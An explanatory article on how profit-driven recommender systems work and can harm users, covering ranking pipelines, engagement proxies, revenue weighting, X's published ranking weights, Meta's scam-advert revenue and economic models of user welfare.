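# Profit-driven recommendation that harms users: addictive games for children and misinformation

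## What a recommender system is and how it earns money

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, games or adverts, for each user. They fill the opening screens of social networks, video and music services, online shops and game platforms. A recommender can show items as soon as the user opens the app, without the query that a search engine needs. The first recommender system, Tapestry, appeared in 1992. *Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a McKinsey estimate that recommendations account for 35% of purchases on Amazon and 75% of viewing on Netflix.

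Suppose a nine-year-old opens a game platform and finds the home page full of games designed to keep players coming back and spending. She played one such game for hours last week, and so did many children with similar histories, so the software recommends more of them. Or suppose a man watches all of a video claiming that a diet cures cancer. Over the next few days, his feed shows him many more false health claims.

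Wang and colleagues write that addictive games tend to suit young children's tastes and fake news can suit the views of a minority of readers, but that a recommender should offer neither. They use these cases as illustrations and give no figures for how often either occurs. In both cases the software has predicted correctly, since the girl does play the games and the man does watch the videos. For most of the field's history, researchers judged recommenders by the accuracy of their predictions, and by that standard both systems are working well.

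### From the catalogue to the screen

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that most large recommenders share, though they differ in detail. The system starts with a catalogue of items. A news organisation writes its own items, a music service gets them from publishers, and anybody can add one to a social network without prior review. Human moderators and automated classifiers remove items that break the platform's rules. The later stages use the items that remain, including any violations that moderation missed.

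The catalogue can still hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens an app. A quick, fairly crude step called retrieval therefore picks out a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes the simplest case, in which users follow accounts and the candidates are new posts from those accounts, plus older ones that ranked well and that the user has not yet seen. Where users don't follow accounts, platforms usually run a less accurate version of the final ranking model that needs less computing power.

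A common choice is a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each item into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the items with the highest totals. The social network X finds posts by strangers this way, according to the code it released in May 2026. On Instagram's Explore page, retrieval brings in up to 1,500 photos and videos, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*. These are either by authors the user has engaged with or similar to things the user has engaged with. A light model then cuts them to 100.

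A model that uses more computation then estimates, for each remaining item, how likely the user is to take certain actions. On Explore, these include liking, saving or resharing a post, looking at it for more than five seconds, watching more than 95% of a video, and pressing "Not Interested". The system combines these estimates into a single ranking score and places items with higher scores nearer the top.

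X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the ten highest-scoring posts could all come from one author. Re-ranking addresses such problems by adjusting the list as a whole. X's system, for example, lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly. Re-ranking can also serve commercial aims, and *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, lists monetization among its goals alongside diversity and fairness.

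Filters remove what should not appear at all, and X runs them twice. Before scoring, they drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords. After selection, they drop deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. X lists no filter for false claims at either stage, though its second list ends in "etc." and so may be incomplete.

As the user scrolls, the platform records what happens. *OneMall* (2026), on the shopping recommender of the Chinese video app Kuaishou, describes the usual form of this record. Each time a user sees an item, the system stores facts about the user and the item together with what the user did, and this becomes a training example for the model. Most candidate items are never shown, so the ordinary record leaves them out. On the shopping app Taobao, the ranking model scores hundreds of items per request,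 and *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes saving the 200 best unshown items from each session so that the work of scoring them is not lost.

Recommendations thus shape the behaviour that trains later recommendations, creating a feedback loop. The girl's hours in a game become part of the data used to build her next home page and those of children who resemble her. The basic design doesn't record whether those hours did her any good. Some platforms do ask users about this. Facebook has asked whether individual posts were worth people's time, and YouTube asks viewers how satisfied they were. But these surveys typically reach a very small fraction of users, as Stray and colleagues point out, while platforms collect clicks and viewing times from everybody.

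### Where the money comes from

Advertising pays for most social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion came from adverts (Meta, 2026; EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Advertising revenue is the number of adverts shown multiplied by the average price of one. Over the year the number rose 10% and the price rose 14%, which together account for the reported 26% growth, apart from rounding (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254).

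The longer people scroll, the more adverts a platform can show them, though it can also fit more adverts into the same time or charge more for each. Meta (2026) reported $59.4 billion in advertising revenue for the second quarter and an average of 3.6 billion daily users across its apps in June, which comes to only about 18 cents per user per day. With that many users, a ranking change that adds a minute to average daily use is worth a great deal, even if no single user would notice it.

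Game platforms earn most of their money from a share of what players spend inside games. On Roblox, players use real money to buy Robux, the platform's virtual currency, and spend it in games that other users have made. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's bookings, roughly what customers spent in the period, were $1.92 billion, and it paid game creators $427.9 million, or about 22% of bookings (Alpha Spread, *Roblox Corp*). About 35.8 million people paid in a month, compared with 151.5 million users on an average day, so fewer than a quarter of users paid. A third of the daily users were under 13.

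When a game earns its income from players' spending, playing time matters mainly because it gives them chances to spend. Many games sell loot boxes, paid items whose contents depend on chance, so a player who wants one particular thing may have to buy many times. The recommender can also take spending into account directly. Roblox's *Discovery*, a guide for game makers, lists the number of days on which users spend Robux and the amount they spend as ranking signals, below playing time.

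A subscriber pays the same fee whether she watches for one hour or fifty, so an extra hour earns the service nothing that month. Its revenue depends on her not cancelling, which should bring its interests closer to hers, since people tend to drop services they regret paying for. But it is very hard to learn from data whether a recommendation makes someone cancel months later, and Stray and colleagues report that current designs struggle with long-term outcomes of this sort. A subscription service may well end up ranking by viewing time too, because it lacks a better measure.

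The link between ranking and revenue can be loose. Stray and colleagues note that services funded by adverts often use one recommender to pick content and another to pick adverts, each with its own objective. Online shopping services have gone furthest in optimising recommendations directly for profit. Some operators, such as news publishers, may not expect their recommender to make money at all.

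Firms also change which signal they favour. In 2026 Roblox shifted its recommendations away from games that bring in money quickly and towards games that players return to over the long term, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). Bookings for the third quarter were $1.7 billion, down 12% on the year before. The new ranking does not account for the whole fall, because new safety tools had also reduced engagement and the comparison was with the enormous hits of 2025. Long-term return visits are still a commercial measure, and they don't show whether a child comes back to a game every day for a month because she loves it or because she loses progress if she stays away.

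### Engagement, proxies and welfare

Engagement is recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing or playing time, comments, shares and return visits. Stray and colleagues' definition adds the condition that designers pick these behaviours because they think the behaviours go along with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. This link is an assumption, because nobody observes the value itself. The ranking therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces one that is hard to measure. For example, playing time may stand in for enjoyment, or a finished video for an informed viewer.

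Optimizing for a proxy tends to make it less accurate. When schools use test scores to decide who moves up a year, teachers start teaching to the test, and the scores become a worse measure of what students have learned. Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law. The same problem applies when a recommender ranks millions of items by playing time, because it will select games that produce long sessions for any reason, including bad reasons.

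Playing time ought to track user welfare, meaning how well off a user is by their own considered judgement. An adult who says on reflection that four hours of videos were a waste has reported low welfare despite high engagement. The definition fits young children less well, because a nine-year-old may not yet have a considered judgement about loot boxes. A parent or regulator then has to judge for her.

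Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person who shares it means to deceive. If the man with the cancer diet forwards the video to his sister out of kindness, he is still sharing misinformation. Researchers who study millions of posts cannot check each one, so they often go by the reliability of the source. This is another proxy, and it misclassifies accurate stories from unreliable sites and false stories in respectable newspapers.

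### Three explanations of the same harm

Suppose the girl loses sleep and spends her birthday money on loot boxes. Staff may have shown the managers that the ranking steers children towards compulsive spending, and the managers leave it alone because it makes money. Or perhaps nobody at the firm has noticed, because the team took playing time as a sign of enjoyment and was pleased when it rose. Or the recommender may have had little to do with it, because a school friend told her about the game and she would have played it anyway.

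*Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (Jannach, Said and colleagues, 2024) describes a social media feed tuned for engagement, where the algorithm comes to promote controversial or even hateful posts because these draw a lot of comments. At first, the firm does not know that engagement is a misleading proxy. Once the damage to its reputation shows, the firm may limit such posts. If it sees the damage and leaves the ranking unchanged, it has accepted the harm. An outsider who studies only the feed cannot tell whether the firm knows about the harm, because the posts and the ranking formula are the same before and after it finds out. Establishing that takes evidence of what people inside the company knew and when they knew it.

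The harm might occur even without a recommender. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers have found broadcast television habit-forming in much the way that social media is, even though it shows everyone the same programmes. They also note that fabricated articles have spread faster on Twitter than genuine ones, but that it is not clear how much of this came from Twitter's ranking and how much from people choosing what to pass on.

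Blaming the recommender therefore requires a comparison. Amplification is the extra exposure a ranking gives an item compared with a named alternative, such as a chronological feed. If the man would have seen just as many false health claims in a chronological feed, the ranking did not amplify them.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A firm that has misread its data may fix the ranking once it has better data, but one that has good data and prefers the revenue probably needs outside pressure, most obviously from the law. If the harm would happen anyway, changing the ranking does little, and efforts should focus on the design of the game or the false claim itself. Many real cases probably have more than one of these causes, and the dispute is then over how much each contributes.

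### How "responsible recommendation" became a research aim

Public worry about recommenders dates largely from 2011 and the debate over "filter bubbles", the idea that personalisation would shut people in with views they already held. Jannach and colleagues trace the research now called "responsible" or "trustworthy" recommendation back to that debate. In August 2017, Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University and Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research ran the first *Workshop on Responsible Recommendation* (2017) at RecSys, the field's main conference. The agenda of the second workshop, FATREC (2018), included what it would mean for a recommender to be socially responsible and how one might distort its users' opinions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) opens with the spread of fake news as an example of a serious threat, and the workshop series continued with FAccTRec's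 *The 6th Workshop on Responsible Recommendation* (2023).

Most of this work tries to avoid harm. Wang and colleagues state this aim strongly, requiring that recommended items have no potential negative impact on anyone with a stake in the system. Taken literally, this would leave nothing to recommend, because any good game can take up a child's whole evening on a school night. Someone therefore has to decide how likely and how severe a harm must be to rule out an item.

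Jannach and colleagues want researchers to go further and build recommenders whose main purpose is a social benefit. They acknowledge that the two aims overlap and that a system built for social benefit can still make money. Their examples include a book recommender meant to interest children in reading and a hypothetical social network that balances political viewpoints as part of its corporate mission.

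Stray and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice because a rule against false information doesn't determine which of the remaining stories a news recommender should put first. Similarly, a platform could remove every game with loot boxes from the girl's home page and still order the rest by playing time. To do better, its designers would need a view of what children ought to get out of games, and a way to find out over months whether children were getting it.

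Such studies require real people and a lot of patience, and researchers in the field have done few. Jannach and colleagues reviewed the 65 relevant papers on recommender systems presented from 2022 to 2024 at SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference, and found none based on a user study.

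## How clicks, time and spending become a ranking

A platform can build a ranking without any such study, because it needs only predictions of what each user will do next. The usual ranking score is a weighted sum of these predictions. Where a firm wants its recommendations to earn money directly, it adds a term for expected revenue:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + k × expected revenue

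P(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this item if she sees it. The weight w₁ sets how much a like counts, and k sets how much a dollar counts. Some terms are amounts instead of probabilities, such as expected minutes of play. A weight can also be negative, so that a likely complaint lowers an item's rank. A designer who could predict harm could subtract that too. Firms use different terms and weights. Facebook in 2018 gave different weights to likes and emoji reactions, and Roblox counts both playing time and spending.

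### Learning the predictions

To train the model to predict replies, engineers label each record of a user seeing a post 1 if she replied and 0 if she didn't. The model estimates the probability of a reply, and a loss function measures how far off the estimate was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model put the chance of a reply at 20%, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, when the user doesn't reply and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, when she does. The second loss is larger because the model had given a reply a lower probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters over many millions of examples to reduce the total loss. About 2% of the posts to which a well-trained model gives a 2% chance of a reply should get one.

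The logs are biased toward items that were already ranked high, since people click the top item partly because it is at the top. Without a correction, a model trained on these clicks would overestimate how much people like those items. One common remedy is to include each item's position as an input during training, then give every candidate the same position when ranking.

A simple way to score a game for revenue is to multiply the chance that a player will spend money by the average amount that spenders pay. A 2% chance of spending $10 and a 0.2% chance of spending $100 both give an expected 20 cents, so the two games get the same score, even though the second takes its money from a few players who each lose a lot.

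### Two games and one weight

Suppose a game platform is ranking two games. It expects game A to give 20 minutes of play and $0.02 in revenue, and game B to give 16 minutes and $0.20. It scores each game as minutes + k × dollars. At k = 0, revenue doesn't count, and A leads by 20 to 16. At k = 30, A scores 20 + 0.6 = 20.6 and B scores 16 + 6 = 22, so B leads. The order flips at k ≈ 22.2, where B's extra 18 cents offset its four fewer minutes, even though the games and how much players like them stay the same.

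Predictions also differ between users. With k = 15, A still ranks first for the average player, by 20.3 to 19. But if one girl has bought a lot of loot boxes before, the model might predict that she will spend 50 cents in B and still only 2 cents in A. B then scores 23.5 for her and goes to the top of her page. When the revenue prediction is personal, a single value of k for everyone sends the spending game to the children who spend most, even though nobody at the company decided to do that.

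Staff have to choose k and the other weights themselves, because the logs don't show how many minutes a dollar is worth. They usually do this with an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to the old or new weights, wait a few days or weeks, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, staff can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the weights.

In the example, 100,000 plays of A would bring in 2 million minutes and $2,000, and 100,000 plays of B would bring in 1.6 million minutes and $20,000. A real test would show a much smaller gap, since most pairs of games would not swap places. Whether k = 30 "won" depends on whether the company cares more about minutes or revenue. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a systematic review of 135 papers, lists the usual measures of business value: clicks, the share of users who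 go on to buy, revenue, which products sell, and engagement. None of these measures records whether players were glad they played, and a two-week test will miss those who give up in the third month.

### Building profit into recommendations

Some methods that De Biasio and colleagues cover start from the customer's buying habits. If a customer never pays more than $50 for shoes, a shop can stop showing her $200 pairs. It can also avoid recommending a second laptop to somebody who bought one last week. Customers get better suggestions and the shop sells more. Other methods start from what the firm would like to sell, and De Biasio and colleagues concede that these "may not recommend what is best for users".

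The simplest of them keeps the existing model and re-ranks its output to account for profit margin. Suppose a shopper has a 5% chance of buying one pair of headphones, on which the shop makes $4, and a 3% chance of buying another, on which it makes $10. The first pair is more likely to sell, but the second ranks higher after re-ranking because its expected profit is 30 cents, compared with 20 cents for the first. Since the re-ranking is a separate step, the shop can measure and limit its effect, for instance by letting two items swap only when the shopper is about equally likely to buy either.

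A firm can also put profit into the training loss. An ordinary loss penalises the model equally for missing a $1 purchase and a $100 one. A profit-weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by the money at stake, so the model learns most from its errors on large purchases. This is much harder for outsiders to detect, because the ranking formula may contain no k or other revenue term even though the model has learned to favour revenue.

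Long-run customer value is the profit a firm expects from a customer over months or years, usually with later money counted for less. Ranking by it gives the firm a reason to pass up some sales. B's extra 18 cents isn't worth it if one player in fifty quits over it and each of those players would otherwise have spent $10, because the firm then loses an average of 20 cents per player. Ranking this way protects users from harms that make them leave, but compulsive play keeps them, so a child who cannot stop playing also has a high long-run value.

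De Biasio and colleagues' warning about profit is mainly about the loss of trust. Drawing on earlier studies, they call trust one of the most important factors in whether people take up a service and intend to buy from it. Recommendations that lean too far towards profitable items can damage that trust by being irrelevant, manipulative or poorly explained. Customers then resist the suggestions or leave. Sellers may also raise their prices if the ranking rewards high margins.

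This gives companies a commercial reason for restraint, but it depends on customers noticing. An adult shopper can check the price of headphones elsewhere, but a nine-year-old can't find out that game B was ranked first because children like her spend more in it.

### X's published code

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender's code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It first did so in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reported that a file in that release gave a like half as much weight as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much. The release left out the trained model and the data. Twitter had already revised the file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm.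 What does it tell us?*, which warned that platforms often change such weights.

Those numbers are out of date because X has replaced the old system with a model derived from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. X's January 2026 description again gave the final score as a weighted combination of predicted actions, but developers found that the weights were hidden, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). In August X released the weights too, in a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

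*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the main positive weights from August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, gives the weight for reports. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the AI model Claude. He also tracked the weight for "not interested" from August onwards.

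| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In the August release, a reply had a weight of 5, a repost 1, a like 0.5 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and the formula doesn't count likes or reports that a post has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why it is therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude, as people did after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to make any difference. A comment in the code gives this as a reason for the size of the weights.

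Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo, a 0.5% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.001% chance of reporting it. With the August weights, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.02 − 0.002, or about 0.093. For a post starting an argument about parking, the chances are 2% for a like, 3% for a reply, 0.2% for a copied link and 0.02% for a report. That post scores 0.01 + 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.047, or about 0.153, so it ranks above the photo, although the viewer is five times less likely to like it and twenty times more likely to report it. If the chance of a report rose to 0.05%, the penalty would lower the parking post's score to 0.083 and put it below the photo.

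X then adjusts the sum in several ways. It multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, which would leave the quarrel narrowly ahead at 0.115. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%; later posts keep less, but never below 25%. X can also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, which gives the post a chance to collect the data it lacks.

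One of the changes shows how much the choice of term matters. In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X had begun to favour posts by people who follow each other, which would help users see more from accounts they follow. X's code does this by raising the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for these posts. A friend's posts therefore get almost no boost if the user enjoys reading them but never replies.

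Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so a single number from a table of weights means little by itself. The penalty for "not interested" grew between August and December, but the weight of a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. It did become stronger relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20.

### What the code leaves out

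A weight of 20 for copying a link doesn't show what X was trying to achieve with it, or what else happened in the tests that led to it. Much of the ranking also depends on the trained model. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any bias is now in the model rather than in readable code, because the model has learned from likes, replies and reposts which posts attract attention. X included a pre-trained model in its May release. Outsiders can run such a model and study its predictions, which is an improvement over 2023, but this takes far more work than reading a list of weights.

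Parts of the code may also have no effect on the ranking. Mick found that it predicts whether viewers will finish a video but gives that prediction a weight of zero. He also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to the code, the label cancels the points those posts get from replies, but the final switch needed to turn this on is not public. In October Elon Musk, who owns X, announced models that better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end. X did not explain how much these predictions would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

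Readers can't tell from the published code whether X runs it, so having outside reviewers check that the live system matches it would matter more than another release of code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to allow such a check.

Neither Hutchinson nor Mick lists a weight for revenue, but advertising still affects the order of posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, after X ranks posts, it classifies each one as safe or unsafe to place beside an advert, and it can then move posts so that adverts appear next to suitable ones.

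### Advert auctions and Meta's scam adverts

Adverts are ranked separately, mostly by the revenue the platform expects from each. If advertisers are bidding for clicks, for example, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance that the user will click. If an honest shop bids $1 and has a 2% chance of a click, its advert is worth 2 cents to the platform. If a fraudster bids $2 and has a 1.5% chance, his advert is worth 3 cents and wins the slot. Real auctions also consider other factors, such as the quality of the advert, and often charge the winner less than he bid. But a fraudster who expects to take thousands of dollars from one victim can afford to bid high.

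In November 2025 Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal Meta documents written between 2021 and 2025. Late in 2024 the company projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to one document, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud. Another document put the yearly revenue from these adverts at about $7 billion. According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are also likely to see more of them, because the system matches adverts to interests. This feedback loop is especially harmful because it targets people who have already responded to such adverts.

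Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. If those estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% were frauds, and all 100 could stay. Meta instead charged such suspects more, through what it called "penalty bids". In the example above, if Meta halved the score of the fraudster's advert, he would have to bid more than $2.67 to beat the shop. He would then either drop out or pay Meta more. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He also said that in tests scam reports fell and total advertising revenue fell slightly, which would mean that the higher charges did not make up for the revenue lost through the penalty.

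In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February 2025 document reported by Reuters. The cap was about $135 million out of $90 billion, or about 4% of the some $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. The 4% figure makes the cap look somewhat tighter than it was, because when Meta removes a scam advert, the next bidder takes the slot, and the platform loses only the difference between the two, which is 1 cent in the example. The cap also covered honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake, and any firm would want some limit on those. But a limit on lost revenue stops enforcement at the same point whether the team's judgements are good or bad.

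Meta disputes much of this. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view", that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate adverts. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The documents also include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. Meta was therefore trying to reduce the problem, but it considered the cost when deciding how quickly to do so.

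A second Reuters investigation, from December 2025, comes closer to showing what enforcement could do. It appears among the winning work in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered Meta to disband it and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Other things may also have changed in those months, but the share fell by half while the team was working, which suggests that Meta could get it well below 19%.

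## Why clicks and hours can misstate what people want

Even a platform whose staff wanted only to make users happy could go wrong if it judged their happiness by their clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest empties the bowl, so the host concludes that she loves chips and refills it, but she may have been hoping he would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, she would probably have been glad to have more.

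The host relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. A platform that ranks by clicks and hours to please its users makes the same assumption.

### An impulsive and a reflective system

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches a stream of items, such as short videos, and two systems in her mind share control. The impulsive system reacts only to the current video. If the video triggers that system, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective system, which can look ahead, decides whether she keeps watching. It also decides whether she opens the app. The model counts only the reflective system's gains and losses as her welfare.

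Each video is worth v to the user while she still wants to watch, but watching it means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. After each video, she still wants more with probability q, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. Kleinberg and colleagues use "moreishness" for p, the probability that her impulsive system keeps her watching after a video.

Once she has had enough, p determines how long she stays anyway. Counting from the last video she wanted, the expected number until the first that fails to hold her is 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. She did want the first of these, so she watches an average of one unwanted video at p = 0.5 and nine at p = 0.9. Over a whole visit, the averages are:

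videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Unwanted videos increase the first total and reduce the second, and the platform can observe only the first.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five videos and gains 2 from each. At p = 0 she watches five and her welfare is 10. At p = 0.5 she watches six and her welfare falls to 9. At p = 0.9 she watches 14 and her welfare is only 1, although an A/B test would show that viewing had nearly tripled. If p rises above about 0.91, a visit leaves her worse off on average. Her reflective system foresees this, so she stops opening the app and watches nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

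The platform could also have reached 14 videos by finding ones she wanted to keep watching. With p = 0 and q about 0.93, she would want all 14, and her welfare would be 28. The average session is equally long in both cases, so a team that looks only at this average can't tell whether it has helped or trapped her.

Gripping videos are often better, so removing everything moreish wouldn't be ideal either. If v rises with moreishness p, as v = 3 + 0.8p, her welfare is 10 at p = 0, 11 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.9. Engagement can also mislead without any moreishness, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

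Engagement is a fair proxy for what users want if no item leaves them with a strong urge to watch another and all items are worth about the same to them. A platform that accepts uploads from anyone is unlikely to meet either condition. It could check by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop watching.

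### Popular and niche tastes

Ranking by engagement can fail even users who always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items on each visit, and the user picks the one she values more, or neither. Everybody moderately likes the popular items, while a few people love the niche items and the rest dislike them.

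Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, and a niche item is worth 9 to one user in ten and −1 to the others. Doing something else is worth 0, and each value also varies randomly from visit to visit. In the model, users pick an item on 84% of visits when the platform shows two popular items. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to 76% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for the niche fans, for an overall average of 78%. A platform that cares only about engagement on this visit will therefore show two popular items. But the niche item would raise the fans' average benefit from 1.9 to 9.0 per visit. Engagement doesn't reflect most of that gain because a pick counts once, however much the user values the item.

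A patient platform can do better by showing each new user one item of each type and dropping niche items if she doesn't pick them. Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with showing only popular items when niche fans are very rare. If the platform cares only about the current visit, the policy raises users' benefit by 29.3% but lowers engagement by 10.6%. If it values each visit 99% as much as the one before, the benefit rises by 53.4% and engagement falls by only 0.12%, because the trial visits are a small part of a long relationship.

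So a platform that is patient enough can come close to the highest possible benefit and the highest possible engagement at once. It still has to give up a tiny amount of engagement, because when fans are rare enough, the policy that strictly maximises engagement never shows a niche item. A team that always adopts the version with the most engagement in tests could therefore reject the better policy because its engagement is a tenth of a percent lower.

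In the model, users benefit from whatever they choose. Under this assumption, a man who watches videos promoting false cancer cures has a niche interest, and the platform serves him well by recommending more of those videos.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Recommending only worthwhile items doesn't solve the problem, because people may not choose them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives the example of one of its researchers, who ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

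Anwar and colleagues give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user really wants to get out of it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two values. Ratings are also a weighted average, but the researchers assume people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose a man on a video site is also thinking about gambling online. Enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in his choices and 0.75 in his ratings.

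| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Online gambling | −5 | 8 | 4.75 | not rated |

A site that ranks by ratings recommends the documentary, and he goes off to gamble. A site that ranks by clicks recommends cat videos, which keep him from gambling and do him a little good. The best recommendation is the science show alone. If the site also recommends cat videos, he picks those instead, so an extra suggestion can make him worse off.

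The best policy in the model is to recommend the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets from the alternative if he turns the item down. If the alternative is revising for an exam, the site should show him something dull or nothing at all. A firm that earns money from viewing time has little reason to do this.

In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this policy beat ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the alternatives were worse than what the platform offered. Anwar and colleagues also used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but they had to simulate users' choices because the dataset doesn't record which recommended films users saw and passed over. These results show that the policy works if people behave as the model assumes, but not how strongly temptation affects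 real viewers.

Outside entertainment, too, the value of a recommendation depends on what the person would have chosen without it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulated leisure trips and found that a standard recommender left 43.8% of travellers better off than their own choice would have, but 39.7% worse off. Withholding doubtful suggestions cut the share who were worse off to about 31%.

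### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2023 test of real rankings on 806 American adults who used Twitter. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would show them. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

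The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much tweets usually differ). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and contained more hostility between political sides, each by 0.24 SD. Participants felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side after reading them.

Overall, participants wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. For the feed as a whole, time spent and stated preference both favor the engagement ranking, though the preference is weak. The case against engagement ranking here rests mainly on political tweets.

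Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had picked. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more from their own side. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so its results might differ.

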